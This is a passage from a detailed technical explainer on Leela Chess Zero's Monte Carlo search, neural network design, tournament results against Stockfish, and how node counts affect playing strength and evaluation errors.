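The planes always show the board from the side of the player to move, so when it is Black's turn, the program flips the board and swaps the colors. A position and its flipped, color-swapped counterpart therefore give the network the same input, except for the one plane that marks Black's turn. The two positions are likely to get equal scores, though that plane can still cause a difference. The input has no similar adjustment for positions mirrored from left to right, so the network has to learn from its training games that a position and its mirror image are worth the same once castling is no longer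 possible.

The network's output can also change with the seven earlier positions, even though they affect a position's true value only through repetitions. A player who copies a position into a chess program usually copies only the current board. Leela then fills in the missing history, for instance by repeating the earliest position it has. The same position can therefore get a slightly different score when a user pastes it in afterward than it got during the game.

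### What comes out

The policy head returns one number for each of about 1,860 moves that could be legal in some position. The program discards the numbers for moves that are illegal in the current position and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The value head returns the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, but the search uses only Q, which in the simplest case is the win chance minus the loss chance. A dead draw and a wild position in which each side wins half the time therefore both have a Q of 0, and the search treats them as equally good. Users who need a win can change the value of a draw. At the extreme setting of −1, a draw counts as a loss for White.

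Leela has a third output that AlphaZero lacked, an estimate of how many moves remain in the game. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists several possible uses, including better time management and less "shuffling", the aimless moves an engine makes when every option wins. According to *Engine parameters*, Leela's settings documentation, the estimate affects the search only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. A shorter win or a longer loss then earns a bonus of at most 0.03. The bonus helps the engine finish games, but it also means that the engine may prefer one winning move to another that is just as likely to win.

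### Moves without a score

PUCT needs a provisional Q for every move without visits. Programmers call this value the first play urgency.

Sources disagree about the value AlphaZero gives unvisited moves. Lc0's primer says it is 0, a draw. *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2021) treats unvisited moves as losses, worth −1, in its own version of AlphaZero's search. The disagreement may arise because 0 means a draw on a scale from −1 to 1 but a loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting value greatly affects how soon the search tries a move. In the earlier example, where moves A, B and C had priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, unvisited moves started at 0 and the search first tried B on its third visit. If they start at −1, it first tries B on the tenth.

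Any fixed provisional value for untried moves misdirects the search in lopsided positions. If a player is losing and the visited moves average −0.8, a provisional value of 0 makes every untried move look better than the visited ones, so the search tries nearly every legal move before it looks deeper anywhere. If the player is winning and the visited moves average +0.8, the same value makes the search neglect untried moves.

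Leela avoids this by basing an untried move's starting value on the current Q of the position where the player is choosing. It subtracts an amount that grows with the total prior of the moves already visited, up to 0.33. At a Q of +0.8, an untried move starts no lower than +0.47. The developers reason that the unvisited moves have lower priors and are probably worse, and that this becomes more likely as the search goes further down the list.

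### Policy temperature and the exploration constant

Leela also flattens the priors before using them. It raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, where T, the policy temperature, is 1.36 by default. Priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Unlikely moves gain the most proportionally. A prior of 0.001 alongside the same leading moves rises to nearly 0.005, which makes the move's exploration bonus almost five times larger. In the earlier example, a move with a prior of 0.001 could not compete with B until the position had 40,000 visits. With the flattened prior, it can compete after about 1,700.

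The exploration constant c, which multiplies the bonus, is not really constant. Czech and colleagues give a formula based on AlphaZero's: an initial value plus the logarithm of (N + base + 1)/base, where N is the number of visits to the position where the search is choosing. Leela's settings include the same two numbers and add a multiplier for the growth. With the default values, this gives

c(N) = 1.75 + 3.89 · ln((N + 38,739 + 1) / 38,739).

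The table shows how c grows. The last two columns use the estimate from the PUCT example, in which the average at a position is lower than its best move's value by about c·(1 − P_best)/√N. They assume the best move has a prior of 0.5.

| Visits | c | Shortfall with growing c | Shortfall if c stayed at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.79 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 2.64 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 6.71 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
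| 1,000,000 | 14.54 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Up to a few thousand visits, the constant's growth makes little difference. After that, it cancels most of the gain from further search. The shortfall hardly changes between 10,000 and 100,000 visits, and at a million visits it is eight times larger than it would be with a fixed constant. The growth also makes a long search spread its visits over more moves, so the search is more likely to find a strong move that the policy underrated. This trade-off is reasonable for an engine meant to choose good moves, but less attractive to a user who wants the score to settle.

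The estimate covers only one level of the tree, so the table doesn't predict Leela's actual error.

### Batches and virtual visits

The basic algorithm evaluates one position and updates the tree before choosing the next, which would leave a graphics processor mostly idle. But if the search picked a second position before it had the first result, it would pick the same one again, because the tree would be unchanged.

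AlphaZero-style programs usually solve this by counting each pending visit as a loss until its result arrives. For a move with nine visits and a Q of 0.40, this "virtual loss" raises the visit count to ten and lowers Q to 0.26, which steers the next choice elsewhere. Leela instead raises the visit count to ten and leaves Q at 0.40, as if the new evaluation would match the average so far. The exploration bonus still shrinks, so the search tends to move on, but no false losses enter the comparison. According to Lc0's primer, this selects a more reasonable set of positions. However, more visits end up at a position already waiting for evaluation, which wastes space in the batch.

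Within a batch, the search makes its later choices without knowing the earlier results. According to the documentation, larger batches may weaken play slightly, especially in short searches. With several processor threads, evaluations can also arrive in a different order from one run to the next, so two searches with the same network, settings and node count can build different trees and return slightly different scores. A tester who finds a small difference in score between two related positions needs to know how much the score varies when the engine repeats the search on one of them.

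### Remembered evaluations and repeated positions

Leela keeps the network's output for up to two million positions in memory and reuses it when a position comes up again. The output depends on the position's history as well as the position itself, but by default the engine ignores the history when it looks up a stored result. According to Leela Chess Zero's documentation, it may therefore use a score that it calculated for the same position after different earlier moves. This means a position's score can depend on which history the engine evaluated first. Including all seven earlier positions in the lookup prevents this, but then the engine can reuse fewer evaluations.

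Leela scores a position as a draw as soon as it occurs for the second time within the search, rather than waiting for a threefold repetition. This is reasonable because a player who could do better by leaving the cycle should have done so the first time. It also keeps the search from using visits to repeat the cycle. If the game later moves past the first occurrence, that position is no longer in the search tree, and Leela removes the draws it counted this way.

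### Exact results inside the averages

Like AlphaZero, Leela uses the actual result where a line ends in checkmate or a draw by rule. It can also look up results in tablebases if the user has installed them. Leela then passes these exact results up the tree when they settle the result of an earlier position. If a move gives checkmate, the position before it is a win for the player to move, however poor the other moves are. If every move leads to an exact result, the position gets the best of those results for the player to move.

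This is minimax, applied only where the values are certain. If a player has 30 legal moves, one of them mate and the other 29 losing, averaging them evenly would give about −0.93, while the true value is +1. PUCT would eventually concentrate visits on the mating move, but the exact rule assigns +1 immediately. It doesn't apply to a line that is merely very good, because a network score of 0.99 is still an estimate.

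Czech and colleagues use a more elaborate version in their engine, CrazyAra. For each solved position, CrazyAra also stores the number of half-moves to the end of the game, so it can choose the shortest win it has found or the longest defense. It stops visiting moves it has proved to be losing. In tablebase positions where the game is not yet over, it keeps using the network's value to guide the search. If it used only the exact value, every winning position would score the same, and the search could not favor those closer to mate. Leela uses its estimate of the moves left for a similar purpose.

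### When the search stops and which score it shows

Under a time limit, Leela also checks whether another move can still overtake the one with the most visits. If the leading move has 3,000 visits, the next has 1,500, and there is time for only 1,000 more, the second can't catch up. Leela stops giving it visits, and once no move can overtake the leader, it ends the search early. The default setting of 1.33 for this "smart pruning" excludes trailing moves somewhat sooner than the arithmetic requires. Pruning saves time in games, but in analysis it leaves the excluded moves with scores based on fewer visits, so a user who wants to compare several moves may prefer to turn it off.

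By default, the current engine displays its evaluation in pawns rather than as Q, using the scale that version 0.30 introduced as an option. Users can instead choose a win percentage or Q multiplied by 100. If a user has told the engine that the opponent is weaker, the search adjusts its win, draw and loss chances. The default pawn score is meant to undo this adjustment and give an objective evaluation, so it can differ from the score that decided the move. For testing, Q is the best choice because it is the number that the search compares. Leela can also list Q, the visit count and the prior for every legal move. The best move's own Q avoids the averaging over inferior moves at the root, but still includes the averaging deeper in the tree.

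The software that runs the network on a particular chip can slightly affect the evaluation. The latest stable release, version 0.32.1 of November 2025, changed how some of this software calculates the chance of a draw, because very small numbers were being rounded to zero. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.1* also lists fixes for two en passant bugs.

### From a tree to a graph

In Leela's default search, a position reached by two different move orders appears in the tree twice. Both copies can use the same cached network output, but each has its own visits and its own average. If one copy has 5,000 visits and the other has 50, the search may rate a move as bad in the first copy and still rate it as promising in the second.

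Czech and colleagues merged such copies into a single node with several parents, which turns the tree into a graph. This makes the averages harder to update. If each visit updated only the path it took, the node's other parents would keep outdated scores. Updating every possible path to the root takes a lot of computation in a large graph and has side effects of its own.

Their solution stores a score in two places, on the merged position and on each move that leads to it. Suppose a move has four visits and a Q of 0.20. Through another order of moves, the search has since visited the resulting position many more times, and its score is now 0.30 for the same player. When the search next follows the move, it compares the two numbers. If they differ by more than 0.01, it stops there without a new network evaluation and passes back a corrective value, chosen so that the move's average becomes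 0.30. For a move with N visits and average Q, and a target V, this value is

V + N·(V − Q).

In the example, the value passed back is 0.30 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.70, and the new average is (4 × 0.20 + 0.70)/5 = 0.30. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would push the average away from the target.) The program limits the value to between −1 and 1. With nine visits instead of four, the formula would give 1.20, so the program passes back 1. The average then rises only to 0.28, and further visits close the remaining gap.

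A merged position gets one score based on all visits to it, whichever path led there. Two move orders that reach the same position therefore get nearly the same value, which removes a common source of contradiction within a single search. The agreement isn't immediate, because the program corrects a move's score only when it next follows that move. The average at a higher position is also no longer a plain average of network evaluations, because it includes corrective values that stand in for visits made elsewhere.

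Merging also assumes that a position's score doesn't depend on how the players reached it. This is not quite true for a network that takes in seven earlier positions, although Czech and colleagues found that the assumption caused no major problem in practice. To prevent endless loops, they merged positions only if they occurred after the same number of half-moves, so the search still keeps separate copies of a position reached by routes of different lengths.

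Czech and colleagues tested the method in chess and in crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. At five seconds per move, the graph alone added about 110 Elo in crazyhouse, and the graph and four other search changes together added about 310. In chess, all the changes together added about 69. The graph used 30 to 70% less memory than the tree, and its advantage grew with longer searches. In crazyhouse, it also beat a tree search that only copied network outputs between duplicate positions. That result comes closest to a comparison with Leela's default search, though in a different engine and game.

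Leela's developers used graph search in tournaments for years before they offered it in a regular release. The engine that played the 2023 TCEC final was a "dag" (directed acyclic graph) version. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* (2025) made graph search available as "dag-preview", with a warning that it was less well tested, and kept the older search, named "classic", as the default. According to the developers' April 2026 report, reposted in *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), they had improved the graph search considerably and would probably drop the word "preview", but had not decided whether to make it the default. Tournament audiences thus see scores from a different search algorithm than ordinary users do.

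### From convolutional networks to transformers

AlphaZero and the early Leela used convolutional networks. Each layer combines information about a square with information about the squares around it, so information takes several layers to cross the board. A bishop on a1 can capture on h8 in one move, but the two squares are in opposite corners of the board.

In 2022, Leela's developers switched to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer uses attention, which lets the calculation for one square use information directly from any other square. The network computes how much weight to give each pair of squares. Ordinary attention includes no information about where the squares are, so the designers have to add it.

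The current design, which Monroe and colleagues call Chessformer, uses the whole position to calculate an extra weight for every pair of squares. A small part of the network compresses the board into a short list of numbers and turns these into the weights, so the links between squares can change during a game. In one part of the network, the weights reflected the moves of many kinds of piece early in the game and mainly the king's moves late in the game.

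Monroe and colleagues measured the benefit by running the same engine with two networks of similar size, a convolutional one with 195 million weights and a Chessformer with 191 million. They ran 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The first column gives roughly how many search iterations the convolutional version could perform in a whole game.

| Iterations per game | Chessformer's wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain |
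|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 846 | 223 | 931 | 112 ± 7 |
| 320,000 | 806 | 186 | 1,008 | 111 ± 7 |
| 640,000 | 779 | 190 | 1,031 | 105 ± 7 |

For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 Elo between versions 16 and 17, which were 14 months apart. The games started from unbalanced openings, which increase rating differences. Both versions had the same amount of time rather than the same number of nodes, and the Chessformer needs about 40% fewer calculations per position, so part of the gain may come from speed.

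A stronger network doesn't necessarily score positions much better. In a smaller experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained networks of about four million weights that differed mainly in how they represented the relations between squares. Compared with the simplest method, Chessformer's method raised the accuracy of move prediction from 56.6% to 58.5% and playing strength without search by 83 Elo, but it raised the accuracy of predicting game results only from 88.7% to 89.0%. Neither accuracy could reach 100%, because Leela's training games contain deliberate randomness and many positions have several good moves.

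The training method has changed too. Monroe and colleagues trained the large Chessformer on a fixed set of self-play games from April 2024, in which an earlier transformer searched 600 nodes per move. It learned to predict the distribution of visits in those searches and the results of the games, and it became stronger than the network that had produced them. Its value head therefore forecasts the results of games between copies of an older Leela searching 600 nodes per move.

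According to the status update that Jung reposted, the developers tried to continue self-play training with BT4, one of their strongest networks, but each time the network only regained its previous strength. Training has also suffered interruptions since January 2026. A storage server went offline during a data center move, and the copying of its contents to a replacement stopped at about 30%.

### Results against Stockfish

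TCEC decides its season championship in a final of 100 games. Leela has won it twice, both times against Stockfish. The table lists some of Leela's finals. The T networks are convolutional and the BT networks are transformers.

| Season | Year | Leela's network | Leela–Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2019 | T40 | 53.5–46.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | T60 | 52.5–47.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | T60 | 45.5–54.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | BT2 | 48–52 |
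| 25 | 2023 | BT3 | 48–52 |
| 26 | 2024 | BT4 | 43–57 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | BT4 | 41.5–58.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | BT4 | 42.5–57.5 |

Stockfish first used a neural network in a final in Season 19, and Leela has not won a season since. The transformers brought Leela close again in 2023, but Stockfish then pulled ahead. Leela has won some of TCEC's shorter events, including two tournaments in 2024 and the 2023 cup, where it beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final. These results depend on powerful hardware. In the Season 24 final, Leela ran on two A100 data center processors, according to Leela Chess Zero's records.

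Leela missed the final of TCEC Season 29, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom, the organizer of TCEC, reported that Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless 59–41 and took its 12th season title in a row. Leela finished third in the qualifying division, despite scoring 50% against Stockfish there. Blass (2026), in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, dismissed that figure because there were so few games, and pointed out that Leela had scored more in each of its recent finals than Reckless did in this one. Leela remains one of the strongest engines. In November 2026, it reached the final of the TCEC cup with a newer network, BT6, and lost to Stockfish 11.5–12.5.

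### Other programs that use Leela's scores

Some other engines run Leela's networks directly, so its evaluations reach many users who have never installed it. Ceres is a separate program with its own version of the search, and Allie combined a Leela network with a different search algorithm. If the value head misjudges a type of position, the same error enters all of these programs, so comparing them can reveal only problems caused by the search.

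Stockfish learns from Leela's scores too. Its developers used more than 100 billion positions with evaluation data from Lc0 for Stockfish 18. For Stockfish 19, they rescored the whole training set with one strong Leela network, replacing each position's previous target, such as an older engine's score, with the new network's output. This makes the targets consistent, but Stockfish's network can also learn any errors that Leela makes regularly. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, but the developers also changed the network design and other parts of the training, so the gain from rescoring alone is unknown.

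Leela and Stockfish can still disagree badly about a position. In a game from the 2024 Chess.com Computer Chess Championship, Leela was losing with Black and built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish's score stayed above +5 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, and they attribute this to changes in the search.

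## Node count and playing strength, measured from 2018 to 2026

Both the move Leela chooses and the score it gives can depend on how long it searches. Testers usually state this budget in nodes.

### What counts as a node

One node is one pass through the basic loop, from selection to backup. A pass usually requires one network evaluation, but it requires none if it reaches a checkmate or a position whose evaluation is already in memory. These passes still count as nodes, so a search of 1,000 nodes may have run the network only 900 times.

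During a game, Leela keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant after each move. Suppose it searches 800 nodes, and 300 of them lie below the move it plays and the opponent's reply. The next search then starts with 300 visits. Leela's two settings for the search budget treat this reused tree differently, as a user of the project's forum explained in reply to a question from tomecki (2018), *Difference between -visits and -playouts*. A limit of 800 visits includes the old ones, so the program adds only 500. A limit of 800 playouts (passes through the search loop) adds 800 and ends with 1,100 visits. Two testers who both report "800 nodes" may therefore have run quite different searches.

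A search with a fixed number of nodes is still easier to reproduce than one with a fixed time, because the number of nodes searched per second depends on the graphics processor, its software and whatever else the computer is doing. With a fixed node count, a slower computer takes longer but should build nearly the same tree. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, needed repeatable scores, so they ran Leela with one processor thread, one position per batch and no smart pruning. These settings slowed the program down without weakening it at a given node count. The graphics processor still caused tiny random differences, which they judged negligible.

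Comparing engines at equal node counts ignores how long each takes to search a node. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobby programmer's experiment from 2021, compared Stockfish 13 using its neural network with the same engine using its older handwritten formula. At 64 million nodes per move, the network version was about 100 Elo stronger. But the handwritten formula ran about twice as fast, so with equal time the advantage was only 50 to 60 Elo. Fixed time is therefore better for finding out which engine wins, though fixed nodes are better for studying how search changes an evaluation.

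### Why more nodes help, and what an unlikely move costs

With more nodes, the search can follow a promising line until it reaches the capture or mate that the network's first estimate missed. The averages also shift toward the values of the best replies. In one of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues recorded the state of a single search at intervals from 100 to a million iterations. The search examined advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually advanced one to d5.

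More nodes also let the search try moves that the policy thinks are unlikely. We can calculate roughly how long such a move has to wait. Suppose the best move so far has a Q of 0.2, an unvisited move starts at −0.1, and the exploration constant c is 1.75. Ignoring the best move's own bonus, the search first tries the unlikely move when its bonus makes up the difference of 0.3:

1.75 · P · √N_parent = 0.3.

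For a prior P of 1%, this gives √N_parent = 17.1, or about 290 visits to the parent position. For a prior of 0.1%, it gives about 29,000. The number of visits required grows with the square of 1/P, so a move with a tenth of the prior needs a hundred times as many.

One visit may not be enough either. If the move is a sacrifice whose benefit appears only several moves later, its first few visits may all return about −0.1. After k visits, the formula divides the bonus by k + 1, so the wait before each new visit grows.

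| Prior | First visit | Second visit | Fifth visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 47 | 290 |
| 1% | 290 | 1,200 | 7,300 |
| 0.1% | 29,000 | 120,000 | 730,000 |

These numbers are approximate. If the best move has a prior of 50% and has received nearly all the visits, its own exploration bonus delays the first try of a move with a 1% prior from 290 visits to about 390. Leela also increases c during long searches, so it first tries a move with a 0.1% prior after about 12,000 visits instead of 29,000. The priors in the table are those after Leela has flattened them.

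Whether the search tries a move depends on how many visits reach the position where the move is available, which may be deep in the tree. If a key move with a prior of 1% comes two half-moves into a line, and a quarter of all visits reach that position, the whole search needs about 1,200 nodes to try the move once. A search of 400 nodes would try such a move at the root but not at that depth.

### Measurements of strength

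DeepMind measured how AlphaZero's strength changed with thinking time, which is roughly proportional to node count on fixed hardware. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues used Stockfish with 40 milliseconds per move as the reference point and gave both programs increasing amounts of time. At the reported speeds, AlphaZero searches about 3,200 positions in 40 milliseconds and Stockfish searches about 2.8 million. AlphaZero gained more Elo from additional time than Stockfish did, which was surprising because many programmers believed that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess.

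AlphaZero won a 2018 match against Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

For Leela, the hobby programmer's 2021 test is one of the few to cover a wide range of node counts. It included more than 110,000 games, most of them at low node counts. To relate the results to human ratings, the tester used an older engine, Fruit 2.2.1, which was rated 2830 on a list calibrated with games between computers and people. On this scale, Leela's rating was above 2200 with one node per move and about 3000 with 100 nodes.

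Fluri and colleagues relied on this test to estimate Leela's strength at about 3000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. They needed the estimate because a chess player had questioned whether Leela was superhuman at the 100 to 1,600 nodes used in most of their experiments. The player later agreed that it almost certainly was, at least with a few hundred nodes or more. The exact ratings are much less certain, because the scale depends on one engine's old rating and the test used only one Leela network.

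*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a more controlled experiment in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play to 0 Elo and measure how far each network fell short of it.

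Jones trained all the networks with searches of 64 nodes, then let some of the 9×9 networks play with 1 to 512 nodes. As the node count increased, each network's strength rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to part of the data for one small network and used it to accurately predict the network's strength at larger node counts.

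Jones also found that more training can make up for less search, and vice versa. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could reach the same strength using about a fifteenth of the computation during play. For example, if a network needs 480 nodes to reach a given strength, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 32. Further training can't reduce the search below one node, which is the minimum.

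Jones had expected the same gain in strength to take much less computation during play than in training. Jones's explanation for the small difference is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve the network on every position it might meet. The numbers come from one simple game on small boards, and nobody has shown that the ratio of 10 to 15 holds for chess.

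### Playing without search

The simplest way for a network to play chess without a tree is to play the move with the highest prior, which takes one evaluation and is the same as a budget of one node. A program can also evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is a search one half-move deep and takes 20 to 30 evaluations per move, though people call it "searchless" too.

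Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared both methods with a normal search. They ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs and tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. Leela used T82, a large convolutional network.

| | Policy only | Value only | Search of 400 nodes |
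|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search added 566 Elo to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. The weaker network gained more, presumably because it made more mistakes for the search to correct. Leela's value head without a tree came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 nodes. As in Hex, a better network replaced most of the search. But at 400 nodes each, Leela was 388 points stronger than AlphaZero, so we can infer little about strength from a node count unless we also know the network.

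Monroe and colleagues repeated this kind of tournament in 2026 with newer networks and 200 games per pair. The Chessformer with 191 million weights reached 2374 Elo when choosing moves by policy and 2466 when choosing by value, with margins of error of about 37 points. Choosing by value took 20 times as much computation per move and added only 92 points. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) reported an even smaller gain, from 2347 to 2385, for an earlier transformer from the same project.

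The convolutional network in Monroe and colleagues' tournament reached 2096 by policy and 2168 by value. The Chessformer therefore led by almost 300 points without search, compared with the 105 to 112 points it added to the full engine. Search probably narrows the gap in playing strength because it corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes. But the two tests used different openings and opponents, and the share of draws may also have differed, so we can't say how much of the reduction is due to search.

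These ratings are not directly comparable with grandmasters' ratings or with those in the hobby programmer's test, because the opponents were different. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They then fixed this network's tournament rating at 2299, which set the level of every other rating in the table. Monroe and colleagues used the same number for the same network in their tournament.

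Ratings are most useful for comparing programs that played in the same tournament, because even a shared reference point doesn't make them fully comparable. Monroe and Chalmers listed AlphaZero's policy at 1620, a number they took from Ruoss and colleagues' paper. A later version of that paper gives 1777, although both lists put the reference network at 2299. The differences between ratings can also change. Search with 400 nodes added 566 points to Leela's policy in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, whereas the hobby programmer's test implies a gain of nearly 1,000 for a different network.

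### Leela's nodes and Stockfish's nodes

Stockfish also reports nodes, but its nodes are positions in an alpha-beta search. Each takes far less computation than a Leela node and provides less information. To test the two engines at equal strength, Fluri and colleagues gave Leela 400 nodes and changed Stockfish 15.1's budget until a match of at least 1,000 games ended roughly even.

| Engine | Nodes for equal strength | Nodes per Leela node |
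|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | 1 |
| Stockfish with its neural network | about 81,000 | about 200 |
| Stockfish with its handwritten formula | about 4,100,000 | about 10,000 |

These numbers can't be used to convert Leela nodes to Stockfish nodes in general. In Jon Mike's 2019 forum test, *Leela vs Stockfish*, a Leela network with one node per move scored 91.5% against Stockfish 10 with 750 nodes. One Leela node was therefore worth more than 750 nodes of Stockfish 10, which still used a handwritten formula to evaluate positions, but the test doesn't show how many more. Even if the network and engine versions had been the same, there is no reason to expect the ratio at one node to match the ratio at 400.

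A comparison of Stockfish with a much weaker engine called Movei shows how quickly such a ratio can change. In the forum thread *I am interested in the function f(n,x,y) that means*, a tester estimated how many nodes Movei needed to equal Stockfish 16.1:

| Stockfish's nodes | Movei's nodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 11,500 | 22 |
| 1,024 | 135,000 | 130 |
| 2,048 | 1,350,000 | 660 |

Each time Stockfish's budget doubled, Movei needed roughly ten times as many nodes to match it. The tester interpolated or extrapolated these figures from a limited number of games, but the trend is too large to be explained by rounding.

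The same thing happens within Stockfish. In the hobby programmer's test, the handwritten formula was at least as good as the neural network below about 700 nodes, but at very high node counts it needed 16 times as many nodes to play equally well. *The Stockfish ELO problem* (John Kominek, 2022) reports the same relation between the two curves in a similar experiment with Stockfish 15. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, a search on 64 processor threads needed about twice as many nodes as a search on one thread to play equally well, at a budget of 240 million nodes per game plus 2.4 million per move. Threads that work at the same time can't use each other's latest results, so they examine some positions that a single thread would have skipped.

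### Searching with very few nodes

When the budget is small, the search has little time to correct the policy, and the priors largely decide which move it plays. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, described this influence exactly. They showed that the shares of visits in AlphaZero's search approximate the solution to a simple optimization problem. The solution is the set of shares y, adding up to 1, that makes

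Σ Q·y − λ · Σ P ln(P/y)

as large as possible. The first sum is the average Q of the moves, weighted by their shares, and is largest when all visits go to the best move. The second sum measures how far the shares are from the priors. It is zero when they are equal and becomes infinite if any move with a positive prior gets a share of zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. With m legal moves and N visits, it is

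λ = c·√N / (m + N),

which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the search continues. At first the priors dominate, and later the values do.

We can check this with the earlier example of moves A, B and C. Their priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their values were 0.10, 0.30 and −0.20, and c was 1.5.

| Visits | λ | Best shares for A, B and C | Actual visits to A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 51%, 44%, 5% | 3, 3, 0 |
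| 100 | 0.15 | 33%, 65%, 3% | 33, 65, 2 |

The search reproduces the solution almost perfectly after 100 visits, but it can't with six because it has to divide them into whole numbers.

Grill and colleagues gave this rounding as one reason why AlphaZero does badly with small search budgets. Another is the delay between finding a good move and visiting it often enough to choose it. In the example, the third visit revealed B's true value, but B led in visits only after the 22nd. Small budgets also make it more likely that a good move is missing from the training data because the search never visited it. Grill and colleagues instead calculated the best shares directly from Q and used them for choosing moves, searching and training. This version beat the original in Atari video games and simulated control tasks, especially with few iterations per move.

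A small search can be worse than no search. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of three moves with true values of 0, 0 and 1, to which the policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who picks a move at random according to these probabilities scores 0.2 on average, while one who examines only the two most likely moves and plays the better one always scores 0.

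Their solution is to choose which moves to examine partly at random. The program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's policy probability and examines the n moves with the highest totals. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each move's chance of having the highest total is exactly its policy probability. After examining the n moves, the program keeps the same random numbers, adds a bonus to each total that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

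This can't make play worse. Before the program adds the bonus, the leading move is one sampled from the policy as usual, and the bonus can replace it only with a move whose value is at least as high. The final move is therefore at least as good as the sampled one for every set of random numbers, and so also on average. In the example with three moves, the program examines the good move about 49% of the time. If the bonus is large enough, the program always plays the good move after examining it, so its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

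This guarantee requires the values of the examined moves to be correct. In chess these values are network estimates or averages of them, so the search can still replace a good move with a bad one that the value head overrates. Danihelka and colleagues trained 9×9 Go programs with 2 to 200 iterations per move, and their method helped most at the low end, where the improvement was significant. It also matched the best existing results in Go and chess. They wrote that AlphaZero's original search works well when it has many iterations relative to the number of moves.

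A 400-node search in chess meets that condition at the root, where there are usually about 30 legal moves. But most positions deeper in the tree get only a few visits each, so the problems of small node budgets still affect a large search.

### Diminishing returns

Each doubling of the node count adds less strength than the one before. The ratings that Fluri and colleagues used imply that Leela gained about 120 Elo per doubling between 1 and 100 nodes and about 90 between 100 and 1,000. In the hobby programmer's test, Leela's strength nearly stopped rising after 10,000 nodes per move, though the hardware was too slow to test beyond 100,000. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, measured a gain of only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 nodes with an earlier, smaller network. These are informal tests, and the point where the gains level off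 probably depends on the network.

Stockfish shows the same pattern of diminishing returns at higher node counts. In the forum thread *I try to see how many nodes do engines need*, Stockfish with 50,000 nodes per move beat itself with 5,000 by 39.5 to 0.5. When it played with 50 million nodes per move against 5 million, also a tenfold difference, most games were draws.

Draws are one reason the curves flatten, but they can't be the only one, because Jones's curves for Hex flatten too and Hex has no draws. Perfect play sets a limit in any game, and the gains shrink as a program gets close to it.

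Searching unlikely moves also contributes. A search with four times as many nodes can reach moves with only half the prior probability, and many of these moves are bad. None of the experiments separated these causes.

A flat Elo curve therefore shows that further changes in the evaluations rarely change game results, not that the scores have become accurate. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's scores for related positions kept getting more consistent up to 3,200 nodes, the largest budget they tried.

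Some errors also remain after very large searches. In the game where Leela built a fortress against Stockfish, Stockfish searched 11 billion nodes in one position and scored it +7, according to Monroe and Chalmers. Their transformer, evaluating the same position without search, estimated a 76% chance of a draw.

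## Early tests of the search's errors: solved endgames and altered Go positions, 2010 to 2024

To measure how often a search goes wrong, a tester needs an independent source of correct answers. A plain minimax search can prove short forced wins, and tablebases give the correct result for endgames with few pieces. No such tables exist for full-size Go, so researchers changed Go positions in ways that should not affect the correct answer and checked whether the engine's answer changed.

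### Shallow traps in chess

UCT made Go programs much stronger after 2006 but did poorly in chess. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, traced part of the difference to "shallow traps". A player falls into a level-k trap by making a move after which the opponent can force a win within k half-moves. At level 1, the opponent can give checkmate at once. A minimax search of k + 1 half-moves, run before the player moves, always finds the trap.

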